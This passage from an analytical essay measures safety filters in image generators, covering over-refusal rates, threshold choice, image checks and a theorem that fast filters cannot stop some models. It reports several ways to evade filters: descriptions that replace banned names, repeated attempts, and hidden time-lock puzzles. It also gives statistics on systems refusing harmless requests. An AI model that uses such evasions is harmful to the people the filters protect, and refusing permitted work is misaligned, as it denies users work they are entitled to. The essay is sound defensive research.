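| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They call this a fundamental trade-off. The five averages in the table give a correlation of only 0.7, so the higher figure presumably comes from results broken down by category.

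The averages are lower because DALL·E 3's API doesn't fit the pattern. It refused fewer allowed prompts than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro, yet more of the harmful prompts sent to it had safe outcomes. A provider that adjusts one screener therefore has to trade one error against the other, but replacing the screener may reduce both.

ChatGPT produced safe outcomes 15 percentage points more often than the API with the same generator, but it also wrongly refused prompts 33 points more often. It was worse at separating harmful prompts from allowed ones, with a *d* of about 0.7 against the API's 1.1. The difference was especially large for prompts about individuals' privacy, where the allowed prompts concern fictional people. ChatGPT refused 88% of the allowed prompts in this category and 93% of the harmful ones, while the API refused 7.5% and 55%.

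These figures may overstate over-refusal. Cheng and colleagues told DALL·E 3 to use each prompt unchanged, and ordinary use, with rewriting, might have led to fewer refusals. The label "allowed" also applies to the prompt, not the picture. Through the API, the allowed prompts had an average harmful-content rate of 6.4%, with 16.5% for copyright, so some refusals by image checks may have been right.

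### Refusing the harmless version more often

For prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT and FLUX1.1-Pro refused allowed prompts more often than harmful ones. ChatGPT refused 74.0% of the allowed prompts and 67.0% of the harmful ones, while FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%. Cheng and colleagues describe one pair in which a prompt for a smuggling scene in a video game was refused, but a prompt for a realistic scene on the same subject was accepted.

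If a screener refuses a larger share of allowed prompts than of harmful ones, its scores are wrong for these prompts, and changing the refusal threshold won't correct them. Caution alone can't explain the result. A very cautious screener refuses many allowed prompts, but if harmful prompts tend to score higher, it refuses at least as large a share of those.

ChatGPT's seven-point difference could be due to chance, since its standard error is about six points with 100 prompts on each side. FLUX's fourteen-point difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

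The way Cheng and colleagues built the test may have contributed. In five of the nine categories, they kept an allowed prompt if Chameleon-7B refused it at least one time in eight. For illegal activities, they kept only the allowed prompts it refused eight times in eight. The harmful versions apparently went through no such selection, so the test makes a screener that relies on alarming words look especially bad. But the API and Imagen 3 were tested on the same prompts and still refused the harmful ones more often than the allowed ones, by 6 and 11 points.

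### From borderline prompts to ordinary traffic

OVERT includes its allowed prompts because another model tended to refuse them, so ChatGPT's refusal of half of them doesn't mean that it refuses half of all harmless requests. A language model also wrote the prompts, so they lack some of the variety of real requests. Harmful prompts make up half of the combined test but only a small fraction of real requests, so precision on the test doesn't measure precision in use.

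In OpenAI's own tests with chat refusals on, GPT-4o image generation wrongly refused 14.4% of permitted requests in the testers' conversations but only 0.7% in the real-world scenarios.

A provider can connect the two figures if it knows how common borderline requests are. Let *b* be their share of all allowed requests, *f*_b the false refusal rate on them and *f*_o the rate on everything else. The overall rate is

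*f* = *b* *f*_b + (1 − *b*) *f*_o.

A test like OVERT estimates *f*_b, the rate at which a screen wrongly refuses borderline requests. Estimating *b*, the share of harmless requests that are borderline, and *f*_o, the wrongful refusal rate on ordinary requests, requires real traffic. *f*_o matters a great deal because it applies to nearly everyone. Borderline sets are still useful for comparing two versions of a screen, since a random sample of requests would contain too few difficult cases to reveal a difference.

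### Measurements from 2026

OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5 used only prompts meant to produce violating pictures, so they couldn't detect over-refusal. Evidence about over-refusal in current systems comes mostly from researchers who were studying something else.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined stereotypes in generated pictures by requesting three pictures for each of 1,831 neutral prompts, such as one for a chess player looking at the pieces on the board. GPT Image 2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, returned nothing for 0.3% of requests. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned nothing for 21.2%. Its rate was 44.0% for prompts in the race category, 29.9% for religion and 19.0% for profession.

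Some of the pictures may be missing because of technical failures. Dai and colleagues also selected prompts for which a different generator, Qwen-Image, tended to draw stereotypes, so the prompts are not a sample of everyday requests. Still, they appeared harmless, and the two systems received the same ones.

*FVH-Bench* (2026) tested requests for pictures that don't look overtly harmful but would help someone carry out a harmful plan. Eleven generators refused an average of 2.45% of these requests. GPT Image 2 had the highest rate, 5.38%, while Nano Banana 2 refused 2.99%. Across the two tests, GPT Image 2 therefore refused more of the harmful requests than Nano Banana 2 and failed on fewer of the harmless ones. Both systems still missed nearly all of the harmful requests, which suggests that a screen can be strict about sensitive subjects and still fail to detect a picture's harmful purpose.

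### Setting thresholds by severity

One threshold for every rule would treat a stray logo like a sexual deepfake. If a missed violation costs *C*_m and a wrongful refusal costs *C*_r, refusing is the cheaper choice when

*q*(*x*) *C*_m > (1 − *q*(*x*)) *C*_r,

which means refusing when the probability of a violation exceeds

*τ* = *C*_r / (*C*_r + *C*_m).

With invented costs, this gives:

| Cost of a missed violation, relative to a wrongful refusal | Refuse when the probability exceeds |
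|---|---|
| 1 (a brand logo on a drinks can) | 50% |
| 99 (a sexual deepfake of a real person) | 1% |
| 9,999 (child sexual abuse material) | 0.01% |

The formula requires the actual probability that a prompt violates the policy, and a classifier's score often differs from it. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of violating and permitted prompts, then uses it where only 0.5% of requests violate the policy. Even if its scores were accurate probabilities on the training mix, a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, would correspond to odds of 9 to 199 in use, a probability of about 4%. Given the weights used here for missed harms and over-refusals, that is high enough to refuse a suspected deepfake but not a suspected logo.

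Few providers can quantify the harm done by missed violations and false refusals, so it is more practical to decide which error to limit for each rule. For the worst harms, the provider sets a minimum recall and accepts the false refusals that result. OpenAI's classifier for photographs of children, described earlier, follows this approach. For mild harms, the provider caps false refusals and accepts the resulting recall. The provider can send requests that score just below a threshold to a slower screener or a rewriter.

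The cap on each rule's wrongful refusals has to account for the number of rules. Ten rules that each wrongly refuse 0.5% of allowed requests could together refuse nearly 5% if their errors rarely overlap. A provider should therefore set a limit for the whole system and then divide it among the rules.

Checking such a limit takes a lot of labelled data. To measure a false refusal rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, reviewers need to label about 19,000 allowed requests. Measuring recall is harder, because a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain only about five violations. Reviewers can label extra high-scoring requests to find more violations, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling and still check some low-scoring requests.

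The right threshold also depends on what the system does after a flag. Newsroom America reports that when ChatGPT shows one of its new warnings about child sexual abuse material, the conversation is removed and the user loses access for 24 hours, and that repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. A wrongful report could seriously harm an innocent person, while a wrongful refusal only denies the user one picture. A provider can therefore block a doubtful picture on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence, and human review, before it acts against the user.

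### Who bears the cost

The average rate of wrongful refusals can be low even when the rate for a small group is high. Suppose 1% of the requests that the policy allows come from people who illustrate medical or crime material, and the screen wrongly refuses 30% of their requests but only 0.2% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still about 0.5%, as with the better screener above, but these people receive 60% of the wrongful refusals.

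Game designers are one such group. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map of an escape from a mental hospital. The testers got past some refusals by trying again, but a designer on a deadline may choose a blander subject instead, and that choice won't appear as a refusal in the provider's logs.

Screens can also burden people because of who they are. OpenAI's classifier for uploaded photographs mislabeled more than a fifth of photorealistic adults in the company's own test. OpenAI barred edits to photographs of children at launch, so adults who look young were the most likely to lose the ability to edit their own pictures. In the *IMPLICIT-Bench* results, Nano Banana 2 returned no image about twice as often for prompts connected with race as for prompts overall. Providers should therefore report false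 refusals separately by subject, language and group of people, with enough requests in each category for a meaningful comparison.

When a filter misses a harmful prompt, the person harmed is often not the user. A user whose prompt is wrongly refused knows it and can complain, but the subject of a deepfake may not learn of the image until it has spread, if ever. Wrongful refusals are therefore overrepresented in complaints, and a provider that adjusts its thresholds in response to complaints will tend to make the filter too permissive.

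## Why the prompt does not settle what the image will show

One prompt can lead to many pictures, and many prompts can lead to the same picture, so a screener may interpret every word correctly and still mispredict the image. Uploaded images and the people who see the result add further uncertainty. Changing the filter's threshold trades missed harms against wrongful refusals, but it can't supply information that the prompt lacks.

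### Many prompts, one picture

Someone can ask for a zebra without using the word by describing a horse with black and white stripes. The generator will probably draw a zebra either way, but a list that bans "zebra" stops only the request that uses the word. Visual synonyms like this one can also get requests for forbidden pictures past a word list.

In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), Hoag, Modas and colleagues at Sony compared requests that named a protected subject with requests that only described it. They tested 14 generators in March 2026 on 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. A language model wrote the descriptions, as sentences or keywords, without using the subject's name. A vision-language model then judged whether each picture showed a recognisable celebrity, character or logo.

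Across the 14 generators, about 50% of the prompts with a name produced something recognisable, compared with 27–28% of the descriptions. The generators refused only 7–8% of the descriptions. Three of the 14 were open models that refused nothing, so the 11 commercial systems refused about 9–10% on average.

Amazon's two generators and Runway's refused about 80% of the prompts with a name, including nearly every request for a named character or celebrity. Most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos. But when a longer description or a list of keywords replaced the name, the three generators still produced recognisable characters in 9–43% of cases, depending on the generator and the type of character. A list of banned names would produce this pattern, although the systems' error messages don't show which check caused a refusal.

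Only 7–8% of the descriptions of celebrities produced a recognisable person, compared with nearly half of the longer descriptions of comic-book superheroes. Thousands of people share the same height, hair and eye colour, so these details identify a person less precisely than a costume identifies a superhero. Hoag and colleagues point out that some companies may also have trained their generators not to reproduce famous faces. Blocking a list of names therefore seems to protect real people better than fictional characters, though OpenAI's testers found with DALL·E 3 that clues to someone's identity can still produce a recognisable image of them.

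These rates are rough because the vision-language model was right on only 67.7% of a labelled test set and tended to report protected subjects where there were none. Some descriptions also contained clues besides appearance, such as a company's industry and location.

Someone who has never heard of the character can also write a description that matches it. If the policy forbids the picture, the screen has to block this prompt too, even though it contains no forbidden words and the user did not intend to copy anything.

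### One prompt, many pictures

An early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, including the picnic prompt mentioned earlier and one describing a woman's shocked face. OpenAI saw the problem in pictures of both men and women, but most clearly in those of women, and it cites research showing that models trained on images and text tend to sexualise women and girls. The cause is what the generator learned, so a screener that reads only the prompt has nothing to detect.

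The opposite error also occurs, when a flagged prompt produces a safe picture. As described earlier, this made prompt-based labels unreliable for DALL·E 3's classifier of sexual images. OpenAI corrected the labels with a Microsoft service that scores the images themselves, and chose the cut-off score by checking 1,024 images by hand. The table shows how the correction changed the results.

| Measure | Labels from prompts | Corrected labels |
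|---|---|---|
| AUC, pictures from the early trial | 73.9 | 81.1 |
| Sexual pictures caught, early trial | 83.0% | 89.8% |
| Sexual pictures caught, 64 difficult cases | 10.9% | 37.5% |
| Harmless pictures flagged, separate test set | 16.9% | 9.6% |

AUC is the chance, in percent, that the classifier gives a random sexual picture a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50. The classifier still caught about 87% of the sexual pictures in the same test set, so the drop in false alarms did not come from lenient filtering.

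A prompt screen trained on a text filter's verdicts will learn to reproduce them, so it will look accurate when tested on labels from the same filter.

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) shows that the same prompt can produce both safe and unsafe pictures. Its dataset contains ten pictures for each of 7,640 prompts written to produce unsafe content. Of all the pictures, 54.29% were unsafe, but 90.26% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture. The two percentages would match if the prompt alone determined whether a picture was unsafe.

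At least about 40% of the prompts produced both safe and unsafe pictures. This minimum follows from the fact that 90.26% of prompts produced at least one unsafe picture in ten, while 54.29% of all the pictures were unsafe. If *m* is the share of mixed prompts and *a* is the share whose ten pictures were all unsafe, then *a* + *m* = 0.9026. Each mixed prompt produced at least one unsafe picture in ten, so *a* + 0.1*m* is at most 0.5429. Subtracting gives 0.9*m* ≥ 0.3597, so *m* is at least 0.3997.

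Even a screen that knew *q*(*x*) exactly would make mistakes on such prompts. If a prompt gives an unsafe picture 60% of the time, refusing it is wrong in 40% of cases and allowing it is wrong in 60%. The lowest error rate that any prompt screen can reach is the average of

min(*q*(*x*), 1 − *q*(*x*))

over all requests. To do better, the system has to look at the picture.

The risk also grows with the number of pictures per request. If each picture has an independent 2% chance of breaking the policy, a request for eight has a 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, chance of producing at least one violation. A screen tested on single pictures may therefore need a stricter threshold for requests that return several.

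Test sets can record this uncertainty. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) scores each of its 1,184 prompts by the share of the prompt's ten pictures that a moderation model flags. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) labels captions and pictures separately, so its dataset can include harmful captions with harmless pictures and the reverse.

### Different readings of the same words

A screener usually learns from labelled text, while a generator learns from pictures and their captions. So a word may strongly affect the screener's decision but have little effect on the picture, or vice versa.

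As in the adaptive test of SafeGuider, the share of requests that get a forbidden picture past the screen is

P(pass) × P(*V* = 1 | pass).

Suppose two screens each pass 10% of requests for forbidden content. The first passes mostly garbled prompts, which produce the forbidden picture only 20% of the time, so 2% of all forbidden requests succeed. The second passes clear descriptions that work 90% of the time, so 9% succeed. Both screens have the same recall on requests, but the second results in more than four times as many forbidden pictures.

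The Sony tests show signs of such a mismatch. When the descriptions of video game characters grew from about 30 words to 60, the share that produced a recognisable character rose slightly, from 16% to 19%, even though refusals by Amazon's Titan Image G2 also rose, from 36% to 48%.

Google's Nano Banana refused 34% and 39% of celebrity descriptions in two of the formats but 4% in the third. The rate of recognisable pictures varied much less, from 8% to 16%. This evidence is weaker because the system had no error code for filtered content, so Hoag and colleagues counted its unexplained errors as refusals.

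Fame also affected the generators more than the screens. Across all 14 systems, better-known subjects led to 1.7 times as many recognisable pictures as lesser-known ones, but only 1.2 times as many refusals. Some of this difference may come from the vision-language model, which probably recognises famous subjects more easily.

Some mismatches arise because the screener and the generator receive different text. Hoag and colleagues limited their prompts to 75 tokens to fit CLIP, the text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion. A separate screener may read a much longer prompt and refuse it because of a word that never reaches the generator. A developer can avoid this by giving the screener exactly the text that the encoder receives. Detectors that use the generator's own embeddings, such as SafeGuider and InGuard, do this automatically, but an embedding still only partly indicates what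 the picture will show.

### What an uploaded picture adds

An instruction to improve the brightness is harmless by itself, but the picture it applies to may be unsafe. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether image editors take the uploaded picture into account. They collected 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures from eleven risk categories and paired each with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, three would reduce harm, for example by blurring sensitive details, and three had an unsafe purpose. The table shows the share of requests that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini blocked.

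| Instruction | Picture | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Safe | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Neutral | Unsafe | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Harm-reducing | Safe | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Harm-reducing | Unsafe | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Unsafe purpose | Safe | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Unsafe purpose | Unsafe | 87.3% | 81.7% |

Overall, Gemini blocked 87.1% of edits with an unsafe purpose and GPT blocked 81.6%. For neutral edits to unsafe pictures, the rates were only 24.2% and 22.4%.

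The low rates are not necessarily failures. A news editor may have a good reason to brighten a photograph of a war, and the violent content exists whether or not the system edits it. Yang and colleagues call the right response debatable and recorded the systems' decisions without judging the edited pictures. The last two rows show nearly identical rates for safe and unsafe pictures, which is not clearly a fault either, because a system should usually refuse an unsafe instruction whatever the picture shows.

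Comparing risk categories gives better evidence that the systems overlook harm in pictures. Across all instructions, GPT allowed 68.1% of edits to unsafe hateful pictures and 65.9% of edits to safe pictures in the same category. For sexual content, it allowed 14.8% of edits to unsafe pictures and 60.4% of edits to safe ones. Gemini showed a similar gap, at 24.4% and 65.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers have had more than a decade to improve classifiers for sexual pictures, whereas whether a picture is hateful depends more on context.

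The systems also blocked more edits when a safe picture had a subject associated with risk. On safe pictures from the risk categories, Gemini blocked about 11% of neutral and harm-reducing edits and GPT about 7%. On 200 everyday photographs, the rates were 3.6% and 0.7%. A violent theme may therefore trigger a refusal even when the picture is harmless.

Both systems blocked about a fifth of edits that would have made unsafe pictures less harmful. Someone who wants to blur an injury before sharing a photograph may therefore get a refusal.

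Neither model tested is its maker's newest. OpenAI introduced joint analysis of prompts and uploaded images with Images 2.5, which the test did not include, so the results may not apply to OpenAI's current system.

### Harm that depends on the viewer

A hand gesture can be friendly in one country and insulting in another. The screen therefore has to estimate P(*V* = 1 | *x*, *c*), where *c* is the cultural setting in which people see the picture, but it usually receives only the request *x*. Even when the provider knows where the user lives, people elsewhere may see the picture.

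*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 prompts for scenes that look ordinary to most people but have a harmful meaning in one of six world regions. It also includes 2,648 control prompts whose harm people can recognise without local knowledge. At least two independent sources had to document each harmful meaning, and native speakers reviewed the prompts.

A language model then scored every prompt for harm from 0 to 10, once without any cultural background and six times as an expert on one of the regions. On the culture-specific prompts, the model's average score was 7.74 as an expert on the relevant region and 6.92 without a background, a gap of 0.82 points. On the control prompts, the gap was −0.02, so playing an expert did not make the model harsher in general.

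Expertise in one region did not carry over fully to others. The South Asia expert scored prompts about its region 0.58 points higher than the other five experts did on average, and for North America the gap was 1.35 points. In a separate test on East Asian prompts, the East Asia expert gave an average score of 7.45 with no notes. Notes on its own region helped a little, raising the average to 7.67, but notes on Europe made the expert worse, lowering it to 7.16.

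A gap of 0.82 points changes a verdict only when the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The model without a background gave nearly 7 out of 10, so a screen that refused anything above 5 might still catch many of these prompts. But Jang and colleagues told the model which type of harm to score, such as religious or political, while a real screener has to identify the type itself. Filters in actual use did much worse. In a subset of the culture-specific prompts, 96.3% got past both the text and image filters of five image-generation systems.

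The size of the gap also depends on the model. GPT-5.5 showed a gap of 0.58 points on East Asian prompts and 0.25 on the controls, so part of the gap may come from harsher scoring in general. All the judges were language models, all the prompts were in English, and each region combines many cultures. The scores show that cultural knowledge can change a screener's judgment, but they don't measure how offended real viewers would be.

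A provider that refused every scene with a harmful meaning in any region would block many pictures that are harmless to most of its users. It could instead refuse a scene worldwide only if the harm in some region would be severe. For other scenes, it could give an LLM screener notes on the user's region, though this would still miss pictures that cause offence after someone shares them abroad.

### What Ball and colleagues proved

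Better training data could reduce many of these errors, but some failures may be unavoidable however well a developer builds the filter. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that some language models cannot be protected by any filter that runs much faster than the model.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The model produces harmful output in response to some prompts.
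- The filter's developer can send the model test prompts, but the filter cannot see the model's internal workings when it is in use.
- There is a varied supply of innocent prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them. Otherwise, a filter that refused everything would succeed.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. Nobody has proved that such puzzles exist, but cryptographers have had a plausible candidate since 1996. The maker multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*. The solution is

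*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

which means squaring *r* a total of *t* times and keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. As far as anyone knows, a solver who has only *n* and *r* must do the squarings one after another. The maker also knows *p* and *q*, and can replace the huge exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

For example, let *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 5, so that *n* = 33. The solver squares five times, keeping the remainder after dividing by 33 each time, and gets 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The maker divides 2⁵ = 32 by 20, keeps the remainder 12, and finds that 2¹² also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. The shortcut saves nothing with numbers this small, but when *t* is in the billions it saves almost all the work.

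Informally, the theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts *G*, there are a model *M*′ and a source *G*′ of adversarial prompts that can make *M*′ produce harmful output but that no filter running significantly faster than *M*′ can tell apart from prompts from *G*.

In the proof, each adversarial prompt looks like ordinary text but contains a puzzle whose solution reveals a harmful request. Ball and colleagues design *M*′ to recover the puzzle, solve it and carry out the request. A fast filter can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. If the filter accepts 99% of innocent prompts, it must accept close to 99% of the adversarial ones.

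The argument depends on the filter having less time than the model, because a filter with as much time could solve the puzzle too. In the formal version, solving the puzzle takes about *t* steps, and the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^*ε*, for some *ε* between 0 and 1. If *ε* were ½ and *t* were a trillion, *t*^*ε* would be a million.

### How far the theorem reaches

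The theorem proves that some models defeat every fast filter, but a provider may not be using such a model. A generator that could draw only cats, for example, would need no filter to prevent violent pictures. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports more broadly that the results should hold for any filter-based system.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before criminals exploited them, as in a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. This is a reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't show that any image generator in use behaves as the proof requires. DALL·E 3's diffusion model, for instance, learned to turn captions into pictures, which would not obviously teach it to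 find and solve hidden puzzles.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, concludes that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted to capability. The theorem doesn't establish this. It doesn't cover a screener that always uses a tenth of the model's computation, *t*, because *t*/10 grows faster than *t*^*ε*. Equal computation wouldn't guarantee success either, since a screener can have plenty of time and still misjudge a prompt.

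The 2025 paper also covers filters that are slower than the model. These results assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key that anyone can use to hide requests from the filter. They would matter to a provider with reason to think someone had tampered with its model.

A separate theorem covers filters on the model's output, also including filters slower than the model. It applies only when harm is hard to recognise in the output. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

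Unlike the business plan, most forbidden pictures do harm because of what viewers can see in them, usually at a glance, as with a sexual deepfake. Image classifiers still miss some of these pictures, but the theorem doesn't explain why. The theorem is a better analogy for pictures whose harm depends on how people use them, such as a diagram for making a weapon. Such a diagram is easy to recognise, but it can take an expert to tell whether its instructions would work.

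### Filters that edit the prompt

A filter that rewrites prompts has more options than one that only accepts or refuses them, but Ball and colleagues prove a limit for rewriting filters too. Their proof uses watermarks, hidden patterns that let a developer show that its model wrote a text.

Suppose a watermark survives every edit of a certain kind, such as replacing words with synonyms. The theorem then gives a model and a set of adversarial prompts that remain harmful after a fast filter makes any edits of that kind. The prompts carry a hidden request much as a watermarked text carries its pattern, so edits that preserve the pattern also preserve the request.

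The limit this places on a rewriter depends on which edits a watermark can survive, and no known watermark survives all of them. ChatGPT composed a new prompt for DALL·E 3 instead of changing a few words, which could well destroy a hidden pattern. But heavier rewriting also removes more of what the user asked for, so the provider would have to lower *τ*, the required closeness in meaning between the original and rewritten prompts. The theorem therefore gives little reason to avoid rewriting, but it means light editing can't guarantee a safe prompt for every possible model.

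### When the generator reasons

Suppose a user asks for the flag of the country that won the 2018 men's football World Cup. A generator that can reason can work out that the country is France and draw the French flag, although the prompt doesn't contain the word "France". A small text classifier might not make the connection. As generators get better at interpreting indirect requests, more prompts lead to the same picture, and a screener has to interpret more of these requests correctly to predict what the image will show.

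The Sony tests give some evidence of this change. The table compares DALL·E 3 with GPT Image 1, the generator developed from the chat model GPT-4o, on descriptions of about 60 words.

| Subject described | DALL·E 3: refused | DALL·E 3: recognisable | GPT Image 1: refused | GPT Image 1: recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company logos | 6% | 14% | 1% | 55% |
| Comic and cartoon characters | 1% | 15% | 13% | 38% |
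| Video game characters | 2% | 19% | 9% | 34% |
| Celebrities | 7% | 2% | 7% | 15% |
| Superheroes and villains | 22% | 39% | 37% | 29% |

GPT Image 1 produced more recognisable subjects in four of the five categories, including comic and video game characters, even though it refused more of those requests. Superheroes were the exception, probably in part because it refused more than a third of those descriptions.

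Better interpretation is only one possible explanation. GPT Image 1 may draw logos and faces more accurately, which would make them easier to recognise. ChatGPT's rewriter also had instructions to make brands generic for DALL·E 3, and OpenAI loosened its rules on public figures before releasing GPT Image 1.

A model that reasons before drawing is also closer to the kind in the theorem, because it can use a lot of computation to work out what a prompt means. A screener with much less time may be unable to follow the same steps. An indirect request can be enough to get past a screener that lacks the knowledge to interpret it, even without a hidden puzzle or a sabotaged model.

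The provider can reduce the problem by screening the request after the model has interpreted it. If the chat model writes a prompt for a separate image tool, that prompt will probably mention the French flag directly, so even a simple screener could recognise it. The reasoning model in Images 2.0 checks requests at about this point. If a single model interprets the request and draws the picture, there may be no rewritten prompt to check, and the screener has to interpret the user's words itself.

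Reasoning also lets the generator choose a safer picture, as in the thinking mode of Images 2.0. If the generator reasons for twenty seconds before it draws, a slower and more capable screener can judge the request during that time.

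## Checking the image as well, and what each check adds

An image check runs after generation, so it can examine the actual picture rather than predict it from the prompt. It can catch a suggestive picture generated from the harmless picnic prompt, or a face that happens to resemble a celebrity not named in the prompt.

But the request may be the only evidence of what the user intends and whom the picture shows. If a student asks for a picture that humiliates a classmate, the image shows a teenager who is on no list of public figures, and only the conversation indicates that she is a real person.

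An ordinary request can pass the prompt check and still fail the image check. In the forum complaint *API Issue*, the prompt described a surreal television aerobics show with two hosts in goth make-up and leotards. The error gave the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual", which meant the image check had blocked the picture after the prompt passed. Perhaps the generator drew the hosts more suggestively than the developer wanted, or the image check was too strict about leotards. The developer couldn't tell which, because they had no picture to look at.

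### DALL·E 3's image classifier

OpenAI's classifier for sexual content in DALL·E 3's pictures has two parts. The image encoder of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a small network turns those numbers into a score. OpenAI trained only the small network and left CLIP unchanged. Training therefore takes little compute, but the classifier can't detect anything missing from CLIP's numbers.

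Apart from the unreliable prompt-based labels discussed earlier, the main difficulty was pictures in which only a small area was offensive. OpenAI took 100,000 sexual and 100,000 harmless pictures, cut out 20% of the area of each harmless one, and pasted a sexual picture into the gap. A classifier trained only on these could have learned to detect the pasting instead of the sexual content. OpenAI therefore made a matching set with harmless pictures pasted into the same gaps, so that the two sets differed only in what was pasted.

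It also tried scoring three crops of each picture instead of just the centre, and using the highest score. The table shows what each change added.

| Version of the classifier | Sexual pictures caught, early trial | Caught out of 64 difficult cases | Harmless pictures flagged, separate test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned labels | 92.5% | 31 | 10.6% |
| Plus pasted regions | 92.5% | 41 | 10.4% |
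| Plus three crops | 93.9% | 50 | 10.4% |

Taking the highest score from three crops can raise a picture's score but never lower it, so false alarms should rise along with catches. But on the separate test set, neither rate changed. The most likely reason is that the test pictures were square, which would make the three crops identical. If so, OpenAI didn't measure how many false alarms the crops cause on wide or tall pictures.

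The second attempt that DALL·E 3 could make after a flagged picture, mentioned earlier, used a technique called classifier guidance. While the generator removes noise, the system works out which small changes to the unfinished picture would lower the classifier's score, and pushes the picture in that direction. In simplified form, each step includes the adjustment

*x*ₜ → *x*ₜ − *λ*∇log *s*(*x*ₜ),

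where *x*ₜ is the unfinished picture, *s* is the classifier's score for sexual content, ∇ gives the direction in which the logarithm of that score rises fastest, and *λ* sets the strength of the push.

OpenAI tested the launch system on prompts chosen to provoke unintended sexual content, and 0.7% of them still produced it. OpenAI gives no baseline rate. Its evaluations also relied on output classifiers to score the pictures. If the same classifier steered the generator and scored the results, 0.7% is probably too low, because steering favours any picture the classifier scores as harmless, including sexual ones it misses.

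### What each check caught in Images 2.0

To measure what a second check adds, a provider needs the results of both checks on the same pictures. OpenAI published such results for the ChatGPT Images 2.0 test described earlier. An automated grader judged each picture ten times to reach a consensus, and OpenAI recorded whether the image check and the prompt layer would each have caught the pictures that the grader considered violations.

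| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt layer caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| At least one caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Neither caught | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In instant mode, the image check missed 87 violating pictures. The prompt layer caught 60 of them, which is 69% of those misses and 8.8% of all violating pictures. The prompt layer missed 156 violating pictures, and the image check caught 129 (83%) of them.

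Thinking mode gives the same ranking with lower figures. The prompt layer caught 49 of the 107 violating pictures that the image check missed (46%, or 10.6% of all the violating pictures), and the image check caught 184 of the 242 that the prompt layer missed (76%). On this evidence, a provider that could keep only one should keep the image check. However, the comparison favours the image check because it includes only finished pictures that another model had already judged to be visibly violating.

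Checking the prompt as well as the image still makes a large difference at commercial scale. OpenAI reports 4 billion images a week. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 of them broke the policy and that the checks did as well as in instant mode. The image check alone would miss about 51,000 violating images a week, while both checks together would miss about 16,000.

### How much the misses overlap

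Let *m*_I be the share of violating pictures that the image check misses and *m*_P the share that the prompt layer misses. If a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, the share that both miss is

*m*_I × *m*_P.

If the two checks missed pictures independently, the share getting past both would be the product of their miss rates. In instant mode, the image check missed 12.7% and the prompt layer missed 22.8%, so about 2.9%, or 20 pictures, would have got through. In fact, 27 did (3.9%). In thinking mode, the miss rates were 23.1% and 52.2%, so about 12.0%, or 56 pictures, would have got through, and 58 did (12.5%). Had the prompt layer missed everything that the image check missed, 87 pictures would have got through in instant mode and 107 in thinking mode.

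The two checks' misses therefore overlapped only slightly more than they would if the checks were independent. In instant mode, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and the gap in thinking mode is well within chance. It is plausible that the checks are nearly independent, since one works from words and the other from the finished picture.

But it describes only this set of prompts, and an average can hide a subject that both checks handle badly. Suppose half of all violating pictures are sexual and half are hateful, and each check misses 5% of the sexual ones and 35% of the hateful ones. Each check then misses 20% overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 4% of the pictures. But if the misses are independent only within each subject, both checks miss 0.25% of the sexual pictures and 12.25% of the hateful ones, an average of 6.25%.

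Someone who wants a hateful picture has a 12.25% chance of success on each attempt, rather than the average chance. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 73%, compared with about a third at 4%. A person who keeps trying will also drift towards whatever works. If neither check recognises a certain symbol, requests for pictures of it will succeed nearly every time, however good the averages are.

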